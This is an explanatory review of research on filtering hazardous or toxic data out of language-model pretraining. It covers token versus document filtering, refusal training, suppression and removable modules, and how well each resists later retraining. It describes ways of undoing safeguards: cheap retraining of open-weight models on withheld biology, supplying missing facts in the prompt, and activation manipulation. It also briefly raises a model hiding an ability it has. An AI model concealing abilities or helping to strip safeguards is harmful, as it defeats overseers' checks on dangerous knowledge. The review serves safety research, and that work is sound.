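Token filtering keeps more biology than document filtering because many documents mix subjects. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. If the flagged documents were of average length, deleting them would remove non-medical tokens amounting to 9% of the dataset. It would also leave medical passages in other documents. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token, so a document filter could remove every medical passage only by deleting most of the dataset.

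Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters on data from which they had removed between 3% and 50% of the tokens. Among models that were equally bad at predicting medical papers, those trained with token filtering were better at predicting biology papers.

### Measuring the loss of medical knowledge

Rathi and Radford express the effect of a filter as a compute slowdown. They measure a filtered model's loss on medical papers and estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

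slowdown = compute used for the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token replacement predicted medical text only about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was around 1/30.

The 7,000-fold slowdown is probably a less precise estimate than the 30-fold one. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. By that rule, 1/7,000 of the compute corresponds to a model with about 22 million parameters (1.8 billion divided by the square root of 7,000). Their smallest unfiltered model had 61 million, so the estimate seems to extrapolate beyond the models they measured. A 30-fold slowdown corresponds to about 330 million parameters, which is within their range. Each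 filter also used its own best threshold, so the two figures don't compare the methods at the same loss of biology.

A high loss on medical text might also exaggerate how much knowledge is missing, because token filtering prevents the model from learning to predict medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models with questions. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly gave contaminated food as the cause, while the model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media.

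Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. An unfiltered model learns much more medicine as its size and training data grow, while a filtered one gains less from the same growth. This is some evidence against the concern that filters will fail as models become more capable, but the largest model tested had only 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn from the few examples a filter misses.

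A developer can't prevent this loss of useful knowledge by filtering only the later part of training. When Rathi and Radford began masking medical tokens 40% of the way through training, the filter was only about a tenth as effective as when they masked from the start.

### How accurate do the labels have to be?

Token filtering is sensitive to labeling errors. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. To simulate worse classifiers, they reversed some of its decisions at random. Reversing a share r of them gives

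error rate = 1 − 0.89(1 − r) − 0.11r

so reversing 10% raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Even small increases from 11% made filtering much less effective, while further errors made less difference once the rate was high.

A curator with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text. The stricter filter discards nearly all of the unwanted text and much of the harmless text, but enough harmless text may remain for a large model to learn from. When medical text was filtered from the training data of models with up to 521 million parameters, more aggressive filtering gave a better combination of high loss on medical text and low loss on other text, provided the model was large enough. But at any given size, it made the model worse at predicting non-medical text, so a developer needs more training to recover the lost performance.

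Classifiers can also learn from rough labels. Rathi and Radford trained some token classifiers by giving every token the label of its whole sentence or document. Filters based on these classifiers worked only slightly worse than the original. They also labeled tokens with a deliberately weak classifier and trained a stronger model on those labels, which became more accurate than the weak one. The same approach did not work for document classifiers.

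The experiment with reversed decisions used random errors, but many real errors follow a pattern. If a classifier mistakes most texts on animal diseases for human medicine, a model could lose much of veterinary science even if the overall error rate is low. Random errors would leave some correctly classified texts on almost every topic.

### Does a model need to know harmful material to handle it?

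The objection that a model may need to see harmful material to handle it well rests mainly on studies of toxic language, such as insults and hate speech. Longpre and colleagues trained models on C4 after removing different amounts of its most toxic text. The models with the strictest filtering generated the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity. Models trained with the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic pages, were the best at identifying it.

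Toxicity filtering also hurt performance on unrelated questions. Removing the most toxic 24% of the data lowered the average score by 2.0 points and the score on biomedical questions by 3.3. Longpre and colleagues note that this may be partly because the models had less text to learn from. But removing 27% of the data with a filter for low-quality text raised the average by 1.2 points, so the amount of text can't be the only factor.

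Toxicity filters may also remove useful text, some of it unusually good. Longpre and colleagues found that documents rated as highly toxic tended to score higher for quality than less toxic ones. Books were the most toxic source in their study, because many contain strong language and sexual material, but books also scored well for quality. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites two studies in which removing toxic text marginalized both dialects and mentions of minority identities.

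Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on C4 and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive posts, keeping the amount of C4 text the same. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table shows how toxic the models' output was on one test, from 0 to 100:

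| Safeguard | C4 only | With 10% of the data from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The added 4chan text made the model more toxic when it had no safeguards but less toxic with any of them. Steering changes a model's internal activity while it generates text, pushing it away from the direction associated with toxicity. This can harm other abilities, and strong steering raised the loss on ordinary text to 3.23 for the model trained on 4chan, compared with 2.88 for the one trained only on C4. But the model trained on 4chan needed only weak steering to become less toxic than the other model with strong steering, and its loss was then 2.65.

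Li and colleagues explain this by how models represent concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has separate directions for, so some directions overlap. They measure the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

entanglement of i = max |v_i · v_j|

Here v_i and v_j are directions of length 1, so the measure runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same or opposite directions). If the direction for toxicity overlaps heavily with the direction for an unrelated concept, steering changes both. In a very small artificial model, Li and colleagues found that patterns with few training examples were more entangled and adding examples reduced the overlap. They did not measure entanglement directly in the language models, but simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained on 4chan.

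With steering, output was least toxic when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and became more toxic above that level. The best proportion could be different for larger models, or if C4 were replaced with less heavily cleaned web text.

### Why refusal training worked after medical filtering

Rathi and Radford's results for medicine seem to contradict the objection. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token replacement refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without noticeably refusing more ordinary requests. The model trained with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

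The advantage over the unfiltered model therefore depended on replacement and does not extend to filtering in general. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model with little or no training on medical words can recognize medical questions by those unfamiliar words, and can learn to refuse the questions without understanding them. Document filtering may make medical words less distinctive because it leaves some of them scattered through the remaining documents, but Rathi and Radford did not test that explanation.

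Toxic language usually lacks a distinctive vocabulary. An insult can consist entirely of common words, and a polite sentence can mention the same people or subjects as a hateful one. A model trained without toxic text will still have seen most of the words, but it needs examples to learn which combinations are offensive.

In the medical experiment, the model only had to refuse the entire subject. But a chatbot that avoids toxic language still has to discuss religion, race and disability, and a moderation model has to distinguish hateful posts from posts that criticize hatred.

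Filtering out medical text has effects more like those of filtering out toxic text when a model has to make distinctions within the subject. Rathi and Radford tested whether simple classifiers could use the internal activity of small models to tell papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. The classifiers did considerably worse with models trained on token-filtered data than with an unfiltered model, even though they could separate medical from non-medical text about as well. A developer could therefore train a filtered model to refuse all questions about dangerous viruses, but the model would probably struggle to answer a doctor's questions about vaccines while refusing requests for help with a weapon. It might also be bad at screening research papers for hazardous details, because it would have learned too little virology to tell those details from harmless ones.

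## How long does the ignorance last once others can retrain or prompt the model?

A filtered model stays ignorant of a subject only until someone trains it on that subject. For models with public parameters, experiments and estimates so far put the computing cost of this training below $100. Most safeguards added after training cost far less to undo. A user can also get around the ignorance by putting the missing information in the prompt.

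How long the ignorance lasts matters more for open-weight models than for models that developers run on their own computers. When a developer runs the model, users see only the outputs, and the developer can screen requests and answers or change or withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, delete any screening program that comes with it and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Its safeguards therefore have to be in its parameters and survive retraining. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training it takes to restore a capability that a safeguard removed or prevented.

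### Ten thousand steps of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models on text about the hazardous topics. The models resisted this retraining for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after pretraining, failed within several hundred steps.

The researchers compared filtering with other safeguards, including circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text no longer produces its usual internal activity, while harmless text still does. Before any retraining, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on questions with the answer options shown. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary text unrelated to biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This is probably because circuit breaking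 only blocks the use of knowledge the model still has, so almost any change to the parameters can unblock it.

Directly manipulating a filtered model's internal activity surprisingly raised its score on multiple-choice questions, but not on questions without answer options. The researchers suspect that the manipulation made the model better at guessing from the options. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack.

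Filtering may not have the same lasting effect on behavior. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to retrain into harmful behavior than models trained on unfiltered data, which fits the distinction between propensities and precise knowledge.

### Information in the prompt

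A model can use a fact it hasn't memorized if the prompt contains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and asked each one with and without a passage that contained the answer. Filtering had removed the models' knowledge of the subject, but they still did well when given the passage.

Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts how a model processes text on the subject, wherever the text comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking often failed to answer even with the passage in the prompt. No combination of safeguards held up against retraining and supplying the passage together.

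It's unclear how much a model adds when a user gives it the right document, or a search tool that finds it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this user could also read the document without the model's help. A more capable model might still explain or apply a document that its user could not understand, but their reading test did not measure this.

The same weakness can be useful when a developer hosts the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could serve one filtered model to everyone and connect it to a reference database on the sensitive subject only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

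### Filtering viral proteins

*Deep Ignorance* tested only one model size. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained pairs of filtered and unfiltered models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in millions of these strings.

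The forget domain was viral proteins. The researchers used nested filters to remove them from the data. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the data. The broadest removed all viral proteins and closely related proteins from other organisms, which made up 4.8%. In the 650-million-parameter model, the narrowest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 and the broadest by 0.161, so removing 42 times as much data had only about 1.6 times the effect.

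The damage was mostly limited to viral proteins, and it grew with model size. One test measured how well the models' predictions of mutation effects correlated with laboratory measurements. From the smallest to the largest model, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but by only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, the gains were almost identical (0.232 and 0.231). Much of the loss came from a single family of viruses that the unfiltered models did unusually well on, so the average overstates the effect on most other families.

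Retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance at every model size. The table shows how much compute this took after the broadest filter, counting a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model's loss on viral proteins. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The compute figures for the smaller models are calculated from the rate that Maiwald and colleagues used for the largest.

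| Parameters | Computing needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs | $47 to $79 |

Restoring a larger model takes more computing because each token takes more computing to process and the model has more lost performance to regain. The larger models learned faster per step, but not by enough to make up for the wider gap. Even the largest recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used to pretrain it.

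These figures could be too high or too low. Performance on some groups of viral proteins recovered for much less, and Maiwald and colleagues note that cheaper attacks may exist. They also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. Training ran for fewer steps than for the original models of this design, and the harm from filtering was still growing when it stopped, so longer pretraining might have made recovery more expensive. The costs cover only computing, because most of the relevant protein data is already public.

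Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. They base this on the time O'Brien and colleagues reported for their own attacks, which took at most about 10 processor-hours, or $50, per run. They assume that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a language model. They also treat 305 million tokens as the amount needed to recover the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues describe it as the amount their models resisted. The $50 is therefore better understood as the price of the longest attack O'Brien and colleagues tried. Full recovery might cost more, though nothing suggests that a determined person couldn't afford it.

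### The Evo 2 genome model

Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA sequences, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Two teams have tested how well this filtering withstands attempts to undo it.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining Evo 2 quickly restored some of the excluded knowledge. What the model learned about some viruses carried over to close relatives, but much less well to more distant groups. The model had some relevant information even without retraining, presumably from the genomes that remained in its training data. The researchers don't consider filtering useless, and they say the model's abilities in this area are still modest. *Open-weight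 genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) also retrained Evo 2 and improved some of the abilities that the filter was meant to limit.

Neither team could say what share of the lost ability came back, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. The protein experiment made that comparison for a different kind of model.

### Training against the subject

A filter only withholds text. Glarou and Jaggi also used some of the withheld text to push the model away from the subject during pretraining, a method they call DETER. They removed the most medical fifth of their training data, measured in tokens, and kept the most medical quarter of what they had removed for a second purpose. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, the model took one suppression step on those medical documents. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

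ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × ∇L(remaining text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη × ∇L(medical text)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the learning rate. The minus sign in the first line lowers the loss, and the plus sign in the second raises it. The constant c, which was 3 or 5 in the main experiments, sets the strength of the suppression.

Raising the loss in this way tends to damage a finished model's general abilities. During pretraining, the ordinary training steps in between can repair much of the damage. In the largest model, the loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than in an unfiltered model. The loss on answers to biology questions rose more, by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone.

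The table shows how many million tokens of medical text it took to bring each model's loss on medical papers down to the unfiltered model's level. The third column is for the filtered model after the researchers applied an unlearning method, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression |
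|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, suppression made the model about 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, but the largest model used a different suppression strength, and Glarou and Jaggi pretrained only one model per setting.

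A model's apparent ignorance before retraining was a poor predictor of how long the ignorance lasted. At the largest model size, unlearning raised the loss on medical answers more than suppression did, but the effect of unlearning disappeared after a fourteenth as much retraining. In another comparison, Glarou and Jaggi let the ordinary and suppression steps share the training algorithm's running averages of past gradients. This made the model look far more ignorant of medicine at the end of pretraining, but almost all of the extra ignorance vanished within the first few steps of retraining. A developer who tests a model only before retraining could therefore choose the weaker safeguard.

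Suppression also depends on the filter's classifier. If the classifier mislabels a useful biology document as medical, the model loses that document and may also be trained against it. Glarou and Jaggi did not test how sensitive the method is to such mistakes.

### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Another approach lets the model train on the sensitive text but confines what it learns to parameters that the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of each layer for the forget domain and treat each document according to its label:

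- Text labeled as belonging to the forget domain updates only the reserved part.
- Some of the text labeled as harmless trains the model with the reserved part switched off, so that the rest learns to work without it.
- All other text trains the whole model in the usual way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

This method's main advantage is that missed documents weaken it less than they weaken filtering. Once the reserved part has begun to specialize, unlabeled text on the same subject mostly updates that part too. In a test on English and Spanish stories, the researchers tried to remove Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on just under a million tokens of it.

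Shilov and colleagues also removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 85 million to 92 million for models trained on filtered data and 13 million for a model after unlearning. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5% or 6%. They expect it to share filtering's weakness when a user puts the missing information in the prompt.

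*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives each sensitive subject its own small module. The subjects in its main test were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. The four modules can be turned on or off in 16 combinations, so one training run can stand in for 16 models trained on differently filtered data. A developer serving the model could turn on the virology module for an approved laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Before releasing the parameters publicly, the developer would have to delete the module rather than just turn it off, because anyone could turn it back on.

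In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing modules gave results similar to filtering. When half of the training data had no labels, removing modules worked better. The filtered models then predicted text on the excluded subjects as well as an ordinary model would after 85% of its training, while the modular models did only as well as one would after 60%.

Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens per subject to test resistance to retraining, and they expect an attacker with more data to recover some of what was removed. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

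### Why the token counts differ so much

The amounts of retraining in these experiments vary enormously, even for models protected only by filtering:

| Experiment | Parameters | What counts as recovery | Tokens of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Same loss on medical papers as the unfiltered model | 0.1 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Same loss on biology articles as the unfiltered model | 85 to 92 million |
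| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Higher scores on questions about hazardous biology | Resisted 305 million |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Same loss on viral proteins as the unfiltered model | Up to 1.4 billion |

The two experiments measured different things, so their results don't show that the *Deep Ignorance* filter was 3,000 times as strong as the one in the first row. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the filtered model predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered one. But the unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages and had probably seen few research papers. Brief training on papers teaches a model their vocabulary and style, which lowers the loss throughout a paper. The filtered model could therefore catch up on loss while still knowing less medicine. The suppressed models provide some evidence for this. In longer attacks, they still did worse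 on medical questions than models protected by filtering alone, well after their loss on medical papers had recovered.

O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about particular facts, which a model can't answer just by picking up the style of the field. Their experiment also ended at 305 million tokens, whereas the 0.1 million figure is the point at which a model reached a threshold.

Model size and subject also affect how long the ignorance lasts. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* had nearly seven times as many parameters as Glarou and Jaggi's largest model and had trained on 550 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion. It had learned more about the forget domain, so a filtered model had more to learn to match it. Everyday medicine also overlaps more with the text left after filtering than specialized work on viruses does.

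The Wikipedia experiment suggests that the comparison model's training is especially important. That experiment also measured recovery by loss, and its model was the smallest in the table, but recovery took about 900 times as many tokens as in the first row. The unfiltered comparison model had trained on roughly 137 million tokens of biology articles (3.7% of 3.7 billion), and the researchers tested it on other articles from the same source. A filtered model needed about two-thirds as much biology text to match it.

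Comparing safeguards within one experiment is more reliable, but the results also vary. In the Wikipedia experiment, filtering withstood about seven times as much retraining as unlearning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford found that in models with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering withstood only 1.5 times as much retraining as unlearning, while replacing medical tokens withstood 13 times as much.

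Results also differ for larger models. Rathi and Radford found that as models grew, an attacker needed a smaller share of the original training compute to restore the missing knowledge. In the protein experiment by Maiwald and colleagues, the attacker needed a larger share of the pretraining tokens. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, so a fixed amount of retraining became a smaller share, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Either way, retraining a larger model tends to cost more money because each token costs more to process.

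### What the extra resistance costs an attacker

At the rate Maiwald and colleagues used for proteins, undoing Glarou and Jaggi's filter in their largest model would cost about a fifth of a cent in computing. Adding suppression would raise that to about 4 cents. The twentyfold increase is useful to know when designing safeguards for larger models, but it would not stop anyone at this size. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the amounts are small in absolute terms.

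O'Brien and colleagues similarly point out, about their own result, that someone who can retrain a model for 100 steps already has the hardware, software and skill to continue for thousands at little extra cost. They think good training text is more likely to be the obstacle. The harmless research datasets and tests behind their experiment cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they suggest that collecting suitable text could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert effort. Dangerous material might be even harder to collect. However, nobody has measured how good the text would have to be, and for protein models most of it can be downloaded for free.

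Filtering matters most against people who lack the data or the skill to retrain a model. Someone who downloads a filtered model and only asks it questions will get little help on the missing subject unless they supply the information themselves. A company that retrains the model on its own harmless documents is unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident, but a group with trained staff and the relevant data could restore it at modest expense. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that when both the data and the parameters are public, filtering slows or deters such adversaries but does not block them. It also warns that language models can help people remove safeguards from open-weight biological models, which would make lack of skill less of a barrier.

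If a developer keeps the parameters private, outsiders can't run these attacks on them. Filtering then mainly protects against users who find a prompt that gets past the model's refusals, since the model has less to reveal. Tampering tests can also help the developer tell whether a model lacks an ability or is hiding it. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a model still fails at a task after determined attempts to restore the ability, this is strong evidence that it never had it.

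For open-weight models, Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the sensitive data. Their protein models did not readily generalize from one virus family to another, so an attacker would have struggled to restore performance on a family without data on it. Such controls can work for data not yet published but can do little about sequences anyone can already download.
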